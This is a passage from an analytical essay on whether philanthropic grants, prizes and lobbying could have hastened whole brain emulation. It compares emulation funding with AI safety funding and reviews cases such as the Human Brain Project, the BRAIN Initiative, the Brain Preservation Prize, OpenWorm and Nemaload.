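In the logarithmic model, an extra dollar is worth V/S. The break-even threshold against AI safety was 65 when S was the $130 million a year for brain simulation. It falls to 10 if S is instead $20 million of spending specific to emulation.

AI safety has also grown a great deal since 2012. The last column assumes it now receives $100 million a year, a round number for illustration.

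| What counts as the emulation field | Spending per year | Threshold with $2 million for AI safety | Threshold with $100 million for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole BRAIN Initiative in 2026 | $429 million | 215 | 4.3 |
| Brain simulation, as in the earlier comparison | $130 million | 65 | 1.3 |
| Emulation and BRAIN CONNECTS | $50 million | 25 | 0.5 |
| Emulation alone | $20 million | 10 | 0.2 |

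Narrowing the field from the BRAIN Initiative to emulation alone lowers the threshold about 21-fold. With the larger figure for AI safety, the threshold falls to 0.2, which reverses the answer. A 1% increase in emulation spending would then need to do only a fifth as much good as a 1% increase in AI safety spending. On these numbers, emulation is more neglected than AI safety, and donors could now fund emulation because of the same argument that led them to fund AI safety in 2010.

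The early institutes could have made a similar argument in 2012. If only 1% of the $130 million had been relevant to emulation, S would have been $1.3 million and the threshold 0.65.

But V has to describe the same narrow field, so a small S makes a grant attractive only if emulation research drives a reasonable part of the progress towards emulation. V is negative for a donor who expects emulation to do more harm than good, and a small S then makes the grant worse.

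### Whether general tools do most of the work

Many of the advances that made emulation look more feasible came from people with other aims. Graphics processors are the clearest example. Biologists also have many uses besides brains for the tissue-swelling method, which was reported in 2015. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective bandwidth of neural recording has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, mostly through electrodes and fluorescent indicators used in ordinary neuroscience experiments. If this pattern continues, the $20 million for emulation will be a small addition to a much larger effort, and general neuroscience funding will mostly determine the date.

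The logarithmic model can include both kinds of spending. Let D be direct spending on emulation, G general spending on neuroscience tools, and a the share of progress that depends on direct work. Then

B = V × [a × ln(D) + (1 − a) × ln(G)].

An extra dollar of direct work is worth aV/D, and an extra dollar for general tools is worth (1 − a)V/G. With D at $20 million and G at $429 million, the dollar of direct work is worth more whenever a is above about 4.5%. So even if general tools were responsible for 90% of progress, a small donor should still choose direct work. If a is 20%, a dollar of direct work is worth more than five times as much as a dollar for general tools.

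The comparison with AI safety is less favourable. If only a fifth of the progress depends on direct work, the threshold in the bottom right of the table rises from 0.2 to 1, and emulation loses its advantage from being small. If direct work doesn't help with the limiting input, a is close to zero for the purpose of changing the date, and the low S is irrelevant.

Recording from living brains may be that input, and it looks especially hard for a small donor to influence. Schons writes that optical methods can follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second would require about 700 times as much data, including from parts of the brain that light can't easily reach. He doesn't expect this to be feasible soon. The alternative is learning to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which he calls "surprisingly underexplored".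 He thinks a series of studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could show what data a mammal emulation would need. These studies are a better target for a philanthropist than recording hardware, because few others seem to be funding them. But they are close to the cell modelling that Hanson wanted to hurry, so they carry the same risk of helping neuromorphic AI.

Even the sceptical LessWrong post gives some support to small grants. Its author expects AGI to arrive before emulation and AI to do most of the remaining research, much as Karnofsky had argued that later tools would make early safety work redundant. In a deliberately simplified model, spending $10 million on emulation before AGI would make emulation arrive 0.15 months sooner, $100 million would make it arrive 0.3 months sooner, and $1 billion half a month sooner. Each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount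 of time, so the first $10 million is by far the best value. The author thought $10 million might be worth spending, but not $1 billion. The author also estimated that $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day, much less spillover than the 2011 workshop feared. But getting emulation a few days sooner would matter only in unusual circumstances, such as when a global pause in AI development was about to collapse.

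### What an early donor could have bought

The Singularity Institute could not have come close to affording a mouse connectome. At its 2012 budget, it would have needed more than 150 years to cover Wellcome's imaging costs alone, and 23 years to cover even IFP's $30 million. At today's price, its entire 2012 spending would have mapped about 13,000 fly neurons, less than a tenth of those in one fly, and prices were probably higher in 2012.

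This objection is weaker for the safety funders of the 2020s. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and FHI totaled about $35 million, which would have paid for a mouse connectome at IFP's price, though not at Wellcome's. A donor with that much money could cover about a third of the $100 million that Schons thinks a small-brain emulation needs, but would have to find partners for the rest.

A better reply from supporters of targeted grants is that a small donor should pay for a mapping method and let others pay for the map. If a government plans to spend $1 billion on a mouse connectome and a $5 million project finds a way to do it for $900 million, the project has saved twenty times its cost, and the map may also arrive sooner. This is roughly the case for funding E11 Bio, whose barcodes would be useful to laboratories with much larger budgets. The argument depends on somebody being willing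 to buy the map, and on nobody else finding an equally good method at about the same time. Google had its own strong reasons to automate proofreading. If PATHFINDER works well enough on whole mammal brains, the donors who paid for barcodes may have brought cheap connectomes forward by much less than E11 Bio's cost estimates suggest.

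## The view that small funders should steer public money

A small donor can't afford to map a mouse brain, but can try to influence the governments that can. A $100,000 campaign that changed how a government spent $100 million would have done far more than any grant the Singularity Institute could have made. Readers of LessWrong considered trying this with the Human Brain Project before the European Commission chose it. Nothing seems to have come of it, but other people did influence both large brain programmes without paying for them.

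### The LessWrong proposal

The Human Brain Project was one of six finalists for the Commission's "flagship" awards, worth about $1.4 billion each, and at least two finalists would win. The LessWrong post *Team may be chosen to receive $1.4 billion to simulate human brain* described influencing the committee's decision as potentially "very low hanging fruit". Its author had heard that academic neuroscientists thought little of Markram's work, but believed that so much money would probably attract talented people and bring the first upload significantly closer.

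The author expected the committee to choose roughly at random, so LessWrong readers should be able to do better by discussing the question and voting on it. They could then hire lobbyists, or pay a public relations agency to get good or bad press for one of the finalists. European readers could also contact the programme on Facebook and Twitter, where its accounts had at most a few hundred followers. A 1% chance of changing the decision would be worth 0.01 × $1.4 billion, or $14 million in expected funds, which is more than ten times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2012.

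After Muehlhauser mentioned the institute's advice against hastening emulation, someone asked whether lobbying against the bid would be worthwhile. The author had asked readers not to take firm public positions yet, and later noticed that few seemed interested in working out a better answer. The two institutes leaned weakly in opposite directions, so the author dropped the idea of pushing either way. No lobbying is known to have followed.

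### What the $14 million leaves out

The 1% was an illustration, and it looks high given how the Commission made its choice. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a secret jury of 25 experts made the decision, nearly all of them from fields other than neuroscience. A lobbyist would not have known whom to contact. The Commission withheld the names even afterwards, saying this protected the experts from repercussions.

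The jury also had reason to favor Markram's project. The Commission had set up the competition in 2009 because it feared Europe was falling behind the United States in computing and other technologies, and his promise of a brain in a supercomputer suited the goal of catching up. By the time there were six finalists, a donor had probably missed the best chance to influence what kind of project the Commission wanted.

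The proposal also got bad press without anyone paying for it. In *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, Waldrop described a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences in January 2012 at which neuroscientists attacked the proposal and one of them called it "crap". The Commission chose it a year later anyway. A public relations agency hired by the readers of a forum probably wouldn't have stopped a bid that survived open scorn from neuroscientists.

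The Commission also controlled much less than $1.4 billion. In a presentation to its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) listed planned Commission grants of €381 million up to September 2023, plus €100 million for the following two years. The project ended in 2023, before that last grant was due to start. National governments and other partners were supposed to provide about half of the total budget, and the Commission's jury could not commit their money.

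A fuller version of the calculation is

E = Δp × M × s × (2c − 1),

where Δp is the change in the probability that the project wins, M is the money at stake, s is the share of it that helps emulation, and c is the donor's confidence that hastening emulation is good. The last factor assumes that the donor would do as much harm by being wrong as good by being right. If c is 50%, E is zero however much money the donor can move.

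| Assumption added at each step | Expected useful money moved |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of changing a $1.4 billion decision | $14 million |
| Only the Commission's planned €381 million is at stake | $5.1 million |
| 10% of the money helps emulation | $510,000 |
| The donor is 55% sure that hastening emulation is good | $51,000 |

The last two percentages are invented, but the result is less than Yudkowsky's annual salary at the time. A donor who was 90% sure would calculate a value of about $400,000, which might still justify a cheap campaign. If the campaign had only a 0.1% chance of changing the decision, the value would fall to $40,000.

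The Commission funded the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a material with uses in electronics. If lobbying had led it to reject the Human Brain Project, the money would probably have gone to another finalist, such as robot companions or personalised medicine. A LessWrong reader pointed out that graphene hardware might also affect existential risk, so a lobbyist needed a view on the likely replacement as well as on emulation.

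The calculation also assumes that money produces progress. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* reported that the project ended without simulating a whole human brain. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, a panel still gave the project a very favourable final assessment. The panel praised its brain atlases, its simulation tools and EBRAINS itself, the research infrastructure that succeeded the project. It also credited the project with showing the advantages of brain-inspired algorithms and hardware, so some of the money supported the kind of transfer to AI that safety-motivated funders feared.

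One reader of the LessWrong post warned that if the science was not ready, the money might achieve little and draw talented people away from related work. In that case, winning the award could have delayed emulation. Another reader suggested that anyone who wanted emulation to come later should favour the weakest plausible team, unless they thought this dishonest. So it is unclear what an opponent of emulation should have lobbied for.

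### How foundation meetings led to the BRAIN Initiative

The origin of the BRAIN Initiative is better evidence that influence can be cheap. In September 2011, 13 neuroscientists and 14 nanoscientists met at a country house outside London. The Kavli Foundation, an American philanthropy that supports basic science, proposed and co-sponsored the meeting, according to its *Unlocking the Mysteries of Human Brain*. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Allen Institute for Brain Science co-hosted it.

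Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, gives a participant's account. In the last session he proposed developing tools to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Several people objected that this was impossible or too expensive. The geneticist George Church replied that critics had said the same about the Human Genome Project. That evening Yuste, Church and three others circulated a rough draft of a proposal for what they called the Brain Activity Map.

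Miyoung Chun, the Kavli Foundation's vice president for science programmes, advised sending the proposal to Tom Kalil at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kalil's office sent comments the same day. By March 2012 the proposal was a candidate for the White House's Grand Challenges programme. At a meeting there on 7 August, the discussion moved from whether to launch a project to how to do it. President Obama mentioned brain mapping in his State of the Union address in February 2013 and announced the BRAIN Initiative on 2 April.

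In *Igniting the BRAIN Initiative*, Chun counts more than 1,000 phone calls, 200 teleconferences and 200,000 miles of flights between the first meeting and the announcement. She met 300 scientists and organised four major conferences. In March 2013, her colleagues were starting to doubt that the effort would succeed.

None of these accounts gives a dollar cost. If Chun's time and travel cost $500,000 and the foundations spent $100,000 on each of a dozen meetings, the total would be $1.7 million. That guess is fairly close to the Singularity Institute's spending in 2012. Yuste wrote in 2017 that the government had awarded or committed close to $2 billion. Taken at face value, these figures imply that each dollar of preparation would have brought in more than $1,000 of public money.

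The Kavli Foundation called the Brain Activity Map "a major catalyst" for the initiative. *Report on NSF Kavli BRAIN Mtg 1* (2013) also traces the initiative to meetings that the foundations sponsored. In UC San Diego's *Mapping the Mind*, Ralph Greenspan, who helped draft the proposal, credits Chun with making the connection to the White House. The causal claim needs more care because all of these accounts come from participants or sponsors, who had reason to think their own work mattered.

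Yuste's earlier experience offers a rough comparison. In January 2008 he urged policymakers at a meeting in Washington to bring the physical sciences into neuroscience, and his proposal "went nowhere". In 2011 he had a more specific idea, and a foundation executive worked on it for eighteen months. But the government was also more receptive. Chun writes that the White House was already setting up a working group on neuroscience at the request of Congress. *Making Connections* (McCray, 2013), citing *Nature*, adds that Chun and Kalil had already been in touch about a big neuroscience project. Kalil then encouraged the scientists to think bigger, according to Berkeley Science Review's *The Brains Behind Big Funding* (2014).

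Some large American programme might therefore have appeared without the meeting. But if the foundations raised the chance of a $2 billion programme by only five percentage points, they moved an expected $100 million, almost sixty times the guessed cost. Some of that money was probably not new to neuroscience. The 2013 *Nature* editorial *Head start* noted that the initiative had so far been promised "little new money".

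The originators had much less control over what the programme became. The NIH asked an independent committee to design it, and Yuste was sad to be left behind, though he thought this was best for the project. The *Nature* editorial reported that the ambition to measure every neuron in the human brain was "lost on the starting block", because other scientists judged it inappropriate. Yuste thinks the committee's June 2014 plan kept the originators' key goals, and it did still focus on new tools for recording and manipulating circuits.

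The committee also put more emphasis on anatomical mapping, which emulation needs. This would have pleased a donor who had paid for the meetings to hasten emulation. But the donor would not have chosen the committee, which could just as easily have dropped the part the donor cared about.

### The open letter against the Human Brain Project

Neuroscientists had failed to stop the European Commission from choosing the Human Brain Project, but they changed it after it started. In spring 2014 the project's leaders announced plans to remove cognitive neuroscience from the main programme, which would have excluded 18 laboratories. On 7 July about 150 researchers published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They asked for a transparent review of the project's science and management. If the Commission could not provide one, they wanted the money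 to go to ordinary neuroscience grants. They also pledged that unless the Commission acted, they would not apply for the "partnering projects" that were meant to supply about half the budget.

More than 500 scientists had signed the letter within three days, the news service Science|Business reported in *Brainstorm* (2014), and the total later passed 800. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that a boycott could hurt the project because it needed outside scientists to raise money from their national agencies and to contribute data. Without them, its planned databases might stay empty. Laurent had signed the letter himself, and both men had earlier joined the project despite disagreeing with parts of it.

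In October 2014 the project's board started mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. All but two of the mediation committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point. In their March 2015 report, they found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that some of it went to board members' own projects. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. A separate review for the Commission, which Science|Business described in *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, called for "important corrective actions".

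The board had already voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member board took over the committee's decisions, and Markram lost his place in the executive leadership. The project set aside 10% of its core budget for an open competition to bring back cognitive neuroscience, and selected four projects worth a total of €8 million. Its new executive director said every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. The project also put more effort into data tools with uses beyond brain simulation.

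The letter probably caused much of this. The changes closely matched the signatories' complaints and followed within about a year. Zachary Mainen, one of the organisers, said in *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) that the letter had triggered the mediation, though he worried that the reforms might not go far enough. The signatories failed to get the money moved to ordinary grants, and the project continued until 2023.

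Their success does not show that someone could have bought the same influence just by paying for a letter. The signatories had built their credibility over years of work, and they were offering to give up a source of research funding. They were also defending their own field, and the letter did not discuss AI risk or the order in which technologies should arrive. Moving effort from simulation to experiments and data tools may have slowed one project that resembled emulation while adding to the knowledge that any emulation would need.

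### What the safety organisations lacked

If the guess of $1.7 million over eighteen months is right, the Singularity Institute could have covered most of the cost of the campaign by giving up its other work, so lack of money was not the main difference between it and the Kavli Foundation. But the foundation was much richer. According to *“Explore the Gaps.” A Closer Look at the Kavli Foundation’s Neuroscience Grantmaking* (2022), it had $637 million in assets at the end of 2020 and paid out $36 million that year, nearly five times MIRI's spending. It also funded research institutes and awarded million-dollar prizes. In 2015 the foundation and its university partners committed more than $100 million to brain research. Officials and scientists had good reason to answer Chun's calls because her employer could support a project long after the meetings ended.

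Chun was also asking for something officials already wanted. Kalil opened the August 2012 meeting by asking why nobody could cure schizophrenia and what neuroscience was missing, and the scientists could answer that better tools would help. A safety organisation would have had to explain that it wanted emulated people to arrive before de novo AI, or that it wanted some brain research to stop. Neither goal would have fit easily into a programme meant to cure diseases and create jobs.

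The open letter depended on a different kind of standing. Its signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October, and many heads of laboratories that the project needed. Nobody at the Singularity Institute could have threatened to withhold brain data. FHI was better placed to convene scientists, because it was part of Oxford and had already brought experts together for its 2007 workshop on emulation, but it did not run a neuroscience laboratory either.

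A small funder could have gained some of this standing by paying for neuroscientists to meet and letting them take a proposal to government. This is the most practical lesson of the American case, and a small funder could have afforded a single workshop. But the scientists would have written the proposal. The Kavli Foundation was content to let the participants come up with the Brain Activity Map. A donor who wanted scanning but not models of how the cortex learns would have found it harder to accept whatever the scientists proposed.

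Relying on someone else's credibility also works better for changing a programme's details than for getting one programme funded over another. A neuroscientist on an advisory panel can argue for better tissue preparation or shared data formats without having to persuade anyone that emulation is desirable. Less money would be at stake, but the donor could have a clearer idea of its effect. If such advice moved 1% of a $100 million annual programme into neglected scanning work, the work would gain $1 million a year, several times what either early institute could have spent on emulation.

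### Slowing research without funding it

Donors who think emulation research is dangerous can refuse to fund it, but this has no effect if they weren't funding it already. The Singularity Institute could not take money away from Markram. To slow research that others funded, it would have had to persuade the people involved, support regulation, or get researchers to keep their results quiet.

Persuasion can delay a research programme, but it can also improve it. When American neuroscientists criticised the early plans for the BRAIN Initiative, officials put it on hold and spent a year consulting the field, according to Scientific American. The consultation also made the programme more popular and probably more productive. Critics of the Human Brain Project may have improved it in the same way. A safety-motivated funder who joined a campaign against wasteful brain research could therefore make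 that research more effective.

The Human Brain Project relied on partners for part of its budget, which offered a way to reduce it. By late 2015 few countries had committed any of the money that the project expected from them. Research Professional News reported that the project was under financial pressure from reluctant national agencies, reduced EU funding and widening scientific goals. Persuading one national agency to stay out would have been easier than changing the Commission's choice, but would have removed less money. The agency might well have spent that money on other neuroscience, including work more useful to AI developers than a large simulation.

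Regulation could restrict laboratories that would ignore a donor's arguments. But a rule that restricted emulation research and spared medical research would be hard to write, because both use the same microscopes, recordings and models. By 2015 Japan, China, Canada, Australia and Israel had also announced large brain programmes, so researchers restricted in Europe could have moved or left the work to others.

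A narrower rule might require permission to run an emulation of a person. Small funders have helped start this kind of discussion before. With support from the Kavli Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, Yuste and the bioethicist Sara Goering held workshops on ethical guidelines for neurotechnology and AI. Their model was the Belmont report, which led to protections for research participants. Their guidelines dealt with identity and mental privacy, but a similar effort could address emulation. A rule that applied only to finished emulations might reduce safety, because it would delay them without slowing the scanning and modelling that might lead to neuromorphic AI.

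Silence about results is most effective when few people are looking for the same thing. Suppose that each of n groups, working independently, would make a dangerous discovery once every 20 years on average. The expected wait for the first discovery is then 20/n years. Keeping one group quiet extends the wait from 2 years to about 2.2 if there are ten groups, and from 10 years to 20 if there are two.

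The BRAIN Initiative alone was funding more than 400 laboratories by 2017, so one laboratory's silence about an ordinary result would have made almost no difference. Few people work directly on emulation, so silence is more promising there, at least for discoveries that other neuroscientists aren't pursuing. But academic researchers need publications, and public funders usually want results shared. A donor would have the most influence over publication by paying for the research on the condition that the results be reviewed, but would then be funding the work that produced the dangerous discovery.

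## What small grants and prizes have bought

Since 2007, small donors have paid for a plan for emulating brains, two preserved mammal brains, a computer model of a worm and part of an instrument for recording from live worms. The clearest success was a prize that attracted about $137,000 in donations, but it probably did not bring emulation any closer. The project that worked most directly on the missing neuroscience lost its founder in 2012, after raising about a tenth of the $1 million it needed.

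### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg describes FHI's 2007 workshop, which led to the 2008 roadmap, as field-building, by which he means persuading other researchers that a topic deserves study and showing them that they can make progress on it. The costs of the workshop and the roadmap are not known. If the roadmap took four months of a researcher's time at £60,000 a year, and the workshop cost £15,000, the total would be £35,000, or about 8% of FHI's budget for 2008–09.

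FHI's main funders had not asked for a plan for emulation. James Martin's money was for studying the century's large challenges. Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to meet the requirements of their European Union grant on human enhancement while protecting time for questions they cared about more. If some of that time went into the roadmap, the grant helped pay for it.

People were still using the roadmap more than a decade later. The Carboncopies Foundation scheduled a workshop in June 2019 to review it, according to Wiley, and many of the original participants met again in Oxford in 2023. Sandberg writes that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical reality by then. But most of that progress came from better microscopes, electrodes and computers, which others developed for other reasons. It is hard to name a laboratory that changed its plans because of the roadmap.

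Without FHI, somebody else interested in emulation would probably have written a similar roadmap, perhaps several years later. Academic funders were unlikely to pay for it, since they prefer topics with prestige and a clear place in one discipline, and emulation had neither. The roadmap was a cheap way to define a field. Its effect on the date of emulation depends on how many people it drew into the field, which nobody measured.

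### The Brain Preservation Prize

In 2010 the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American non-profit, announced a prize for preserving a whole brain so well that every neuron's branches and every synapse could be traced under an electron microscope. According to the foundation's *Prize Overview*, the first team to preserve a small mammal's brain would win a quarter of the money, and the first to preserve a large mammal's would win the rest. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000, and two of the foundation's leaders added $6,000, which made the larger award about $80,000.

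The foundation also had to pay for checking the entries. Its president, Hayworth, estimated in *A letter from the President of the Brain Preservation Foundation* that the imaging for the first stage would cost $25,000 to $50,000. An appeal raised $25,259 by January 2013, including $5,000 from Robin Hanson, whose largest previous donation to charity had been about $100.

A cryobiology company, 21st Century Medicine, won the first award in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the second in 2018 with a pig brain. Aurelia Song, then known as Robert McIntyre, led the work. In earlier attempts, antifreeze pumped into unfixed brains drew out water and shrank them to about half their size, so nobody could trace the wiring. Song's team first pumped in glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place within minutes. They could then add the antifreeze slowly, over hours, until it was concentrated enough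 for the brain to turn to glass at −135°C without forming ice.

The evidence that the prize caused this work is unusually good. In a talk transcribed as *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, Song said that she saw the prize while writing a master's thesis on AI, volunteered for the foundation, and decided she could win by combining two competitors' methods. She left MIT and worked on it for about nine months. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, the foundation also helped fund the experiments, which the company designed to meet the prize's requirements. Eric Drexler had discussed the basic idea in a book in the 1980s, but the foundation knew of no earlier serious attempt to test it on a whole mammal brain.

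The first award probably made less difference than the second. Shawn Mikula, a German neuroscientist, had submitted a mouse brain preserved by another method in 2012. Song's team beat Mikula's only narrowly, according to the foundation's announcement of the pig result, *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*. Without Song, somebody would probably have preserved a small mammal's brain to this standard within a year or two. The pig brain might have taken much longer, because few researchers need to store a large brain for centuries.

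The same fact limits the prize's importance for emulation. A laboratory that wants to scan a brain can fix it and start cutting, so long-term storage removes no obstacle to the first emulation. It might affect whose brain gets emulated, which is what most of the donors who explained their gifts in the foundation's *Thank You for Your Support* cared about. One, aged 71, called his motive "completely selfish", and no donor mentioned AI safety in these statements. The donors got what they paid for, except that the judges could check only the brain's structure. The foundation itself considers it an open question which molecular details a brain needs to retain its memories.

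In 2019 the Brain Preservation Foundation planned a second prize, which would give four $25,000 awards a year for ten years to outstanding neuroscience research (Brain Preservation Foundation, 2019). The following year, an anonymous donor gave $1 million for prizes. These awards honour good research instead of setting a target, so they are less likely to make someone leave university and build something new.

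### What the worm's wiring diagram left out

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the cheapest test of whether anyone can emulate a nervous system. It has only 302 neurons and 95 body-wall muscle cells, so modellers have always had enough computing power to simulate them, but they lacked most of the parameter values for the model.

A common simplified equation for the voltage V_i of neuron i is

C_i × dV_i/dt = −g_i × (V_i − E_i) + Σ_j w_ij × A_ij × s(V_j) + Σ_j γ_ij × (V_j − V_i).

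C_i is the charge the cell's membrane stores per volt, g_i is how easily charge leaks out, and E_i is the cell's resting voltage. The middle sum adds the signals from chemical synapses. A_ij is the connectome's synapse count, and w_ij is the strength of each synapse from neuron j to neuron i, which is negative if the synapse is inhibitory. The function s describes how much neuron j transmits at a given voltage. The last sum adds the current through direct electrical connections of strength γ_ij.

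The 1986 wiring diagram gives A_ij and shows which cells have electrical connections, but it doesn't give C_i, g_i, w_ij, s or γ_ij. Even the wiring combines parts of five worms. David Dalrymple, who tried to emulate the worm at MIT, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left.

Modellers can choose values that make the simulation behave correctly, but this proves little. In 2004 a Hiroshima University group used machine learning to find values that made a virtual worm respond to a poke on the head, as Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts. With so many unknowns and so few behaviours to match, a great many combinations of values would fit, and most would fail on a behaviour the modellers had not tried. The programmer of a 2014 robot worm apparently set every connection to either +1 or −1, according to *We Haven't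 Uploaded Worms*, a LessWrong post from the same year.

Worms can also learn, for example that a certain temperature means food. They probably do this by changing the strengths w_ij, so a model with fixed strengths can't learn and doesn't represent any particular worm. The 2014 post proposed a test in which someone trains two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scans both groups, and checks whether the simulated worms also respond differently. Passing this test would be a small version of what people mean by uploading a person, and no project has done it.

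For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, and they could do this for about three worm neurons at once. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 possible pairs, and a recording from three neurons covers three pairs, so testing every pair would take at least 15,000 recordings. Most pairs are not directly connected, which would reduce the work, but no small group would have finished it by hand.

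### OpenWorm and the cost of missing data

OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter his New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience, saw the message, and by early 2011 the two had assembled a team of volunteers to build an open-source model. In 2014 backers on Kickstarter pledged roughly $120,000 towards a version of the worm that people could run in a web browser. The backers wanted an interesting piece of open science, and AI safety does not seem to have been a motive.

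The volunteers described all 302 neurons in a standard modelling language and released their software for anyone to use. They planned to start with one muscle cell and the six neurons that connect to it, then work outwards. In 2015 Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to its goal, according to *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a review on LessWrong. Asterisk reported in 2025 that OpenWorm had made little progress towards a truly scientific simulation over the previous decade because of a lack of data.

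The crowdfunding probably paid for software that the volunteers would otherwise have written more slowly or not at all. But the project relied largely on anatomical data from dead worms, and programmers couldn't make up for measurements that nobody had taken. Better-funded projects have had the same problem. Stiefel (2019) reviewed simulations whose makers claimed to cover a whole brain, and judged that massive investment in computing hardware had not produced remotely satisfactory explanations of behaviour.

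### Nemaload

Dalrymple designed his project, Nemaload, to collect the missing data. He planned to use optogenetics, a method in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them on or off. The worm is transparent, so a machine could stimulate one neuron with light and measure how the others responded. It would repeat this thousands of times, using a statistical program to select which neuron to stimulate next. He wanted to use these measurements to work out w_ij and the other unknowns in the equation.

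In 2011 he expected to finish within two or three years. He gave a 76% probability that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and 99.8% that one would exist by the start of 2020. He left the project in 2012.

In the comments on the 2021 LessWrong review, Dalrymple gave the sums to the nearest power of ten. He had received about $10,000 from Larry Page, a founder of Google, and then about $100,000 from Peter Thiel, but the full budget was about $1 million and Thiel lost interest. Dalrymple had also written that with a million dollars at the start, he would not have cancelled the project when he did. Thiel was one of the Singularity Institute's largest donors around the time he funded Dalrymple, but Dalrymple did not report why Thiel funded the worm project or why he stopped.

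A million dollars was a lot for the safety organisations, but they could have contributed. The full sum was about three-quarters of what the Singularity Institute spent in 2012 and a little over half of its net assets at the end of 2013. The organisations don't seem to have considered contributing. Dalrymple described the project at a workshop that MIRI organised in 2020. According to a participant, the main obstacle he named by then was that nobody was interested in the necessary technology.

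The million would probably not have produced an emulated worm. Dalrymple later thought he had been overconfident, given the microscopes and machine learning of 2012. The instruments improved soon after he left. Between 2013 and 2015 a team at Janelia developed GCaMP6, a family of proteins that glow brightly when a neuron fires. Faster microscopes that light up one thin sheet of tissue at a time appeared in 2014 and 2015. A three-year project funded in 2012 would have run out of money just as the tools it needed became available. Larger laboratories developed these tools for neuroscience in general, which supports the view that direct spending on emulation can do little until the general tools exist.

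The years after 2014 were a better opportunity. Dalrymple said he had been even more overconfident in assuming that other people would continue the work. He recalled that from 2014 to 2017 a student intern looked into the problem for a month once or twice, and that this was between 3% and 8% of the world's effort. That implies a total of about two or three person-years over the four years. Funding one researcher for that period at $100,000 a year would have cost $400,000 and could have more than doubled the total.

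He also had a convincing explanation of why universities left the problem alone. The work needed advances in at least six areas at once, including genetics, optics and computer vision, and academics usually build a career in one. A partial dataset would teach biologists little that they couldn't learn more cheaply, and even complete success would mostly confirm that neural activity encodes learned behaviour, which nearly everyone already believes. Most funders of the life sciences want to cure human disease, and the worm is a poor model of it. When a project is neglected for reasons like these, a donor's money is less likely to replace money that someone else would have given.

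### What researchers have measured since

In 2021 Dalrymple still knew of no published study that combined recordings from the worm's whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton published one in *Nature*. They stimulated individual neurons in living worms, recorded the responses across the head, and reported the strength, sign and timing of signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some signals travel through the surrounding fluid instead of across synapses, so even an accurate wiring diagram would miss them.

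An ordinary university laboratory eventually collected much of the data that Nemaload was meant to collect. If a donor had funded the same work from 2014 and it had succeeded by 2018, the dataset would have been available five years sooner. This would have brought human emulation forward by less than five years, because work on the worm is mainly practice for larger animals.

The worm emulation is still unfinished. An article in Asterisk argues that researchers now need recordings from thousands of worms, and could use machine learning to infer the properties of each cell and connection from them. The author works on this and has an interest in making it sound achievable. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes adding maps of the molecules in each neuron, and still describes the worm as the place to make a first real attempt.

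LessWrong readers disagreed about what to infer from the delay about human emulation. The user jefftk, who wrote the 2014 post, had expected somebody to upload a worm by about 2021. He first guessed that human emulation was hundreds of years away, then settled on not expecting it this century. Another commenter compared the worm to landing a rocket on its tail, where the lack of progress was a poor guide to what was possible until somebody funded the work properly. The objection is fair, because two or three person-years of effort can't show how hard a problem is. For the same reason, supporters of small grants can't claim that money would have bought a worm emulation.

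### The Foresight Institute's grants

Among these cases, only the Foresight Institute has funded emulation research mainly for AI safety. It began a grant programme in 2023, and *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* gives a reason that amounts to differential technological development. Emulation was among the technologies Foresight hoped to speed up.

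Foresight Institute reports its funding areas together, so the amount it has given to emulation is uncertain. It originally expected to give $1 million to $1.2 million a year across three areas. Its *November 2024 newsletter* (2024) reports $1.5 million in grants that year, while its *Fund the science and technology of the future* claims $2 million to $5 million a year since August 2023. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* advertised a pool of about $5 million a year in 2025, and fundsforNGOs lists about $3 million for 2026, spread over at least seven areas. An equal share for neurotechnology would have been $500,000 in 2024 and about $430,000 in 2026. Either sum is more than 2% of the roughly $20 million that the world may spend each year on emulation itself.

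Several of the projects address known gaps. Foresight gave seed money to a plan to control and measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* turns inputs into outputs, which is close to what Nemaload attempted. Another grantee is developing silicon particles that would make living brain tissue scatter less light, so microscopes could image deeper. If that works, it would ease the limit on recording from mammal brains, though neuroscientists who don't work on emulation would benefit at least as much. A third project aims to produce human connectomes faster by scanning expanded brain tissue with X-rays.

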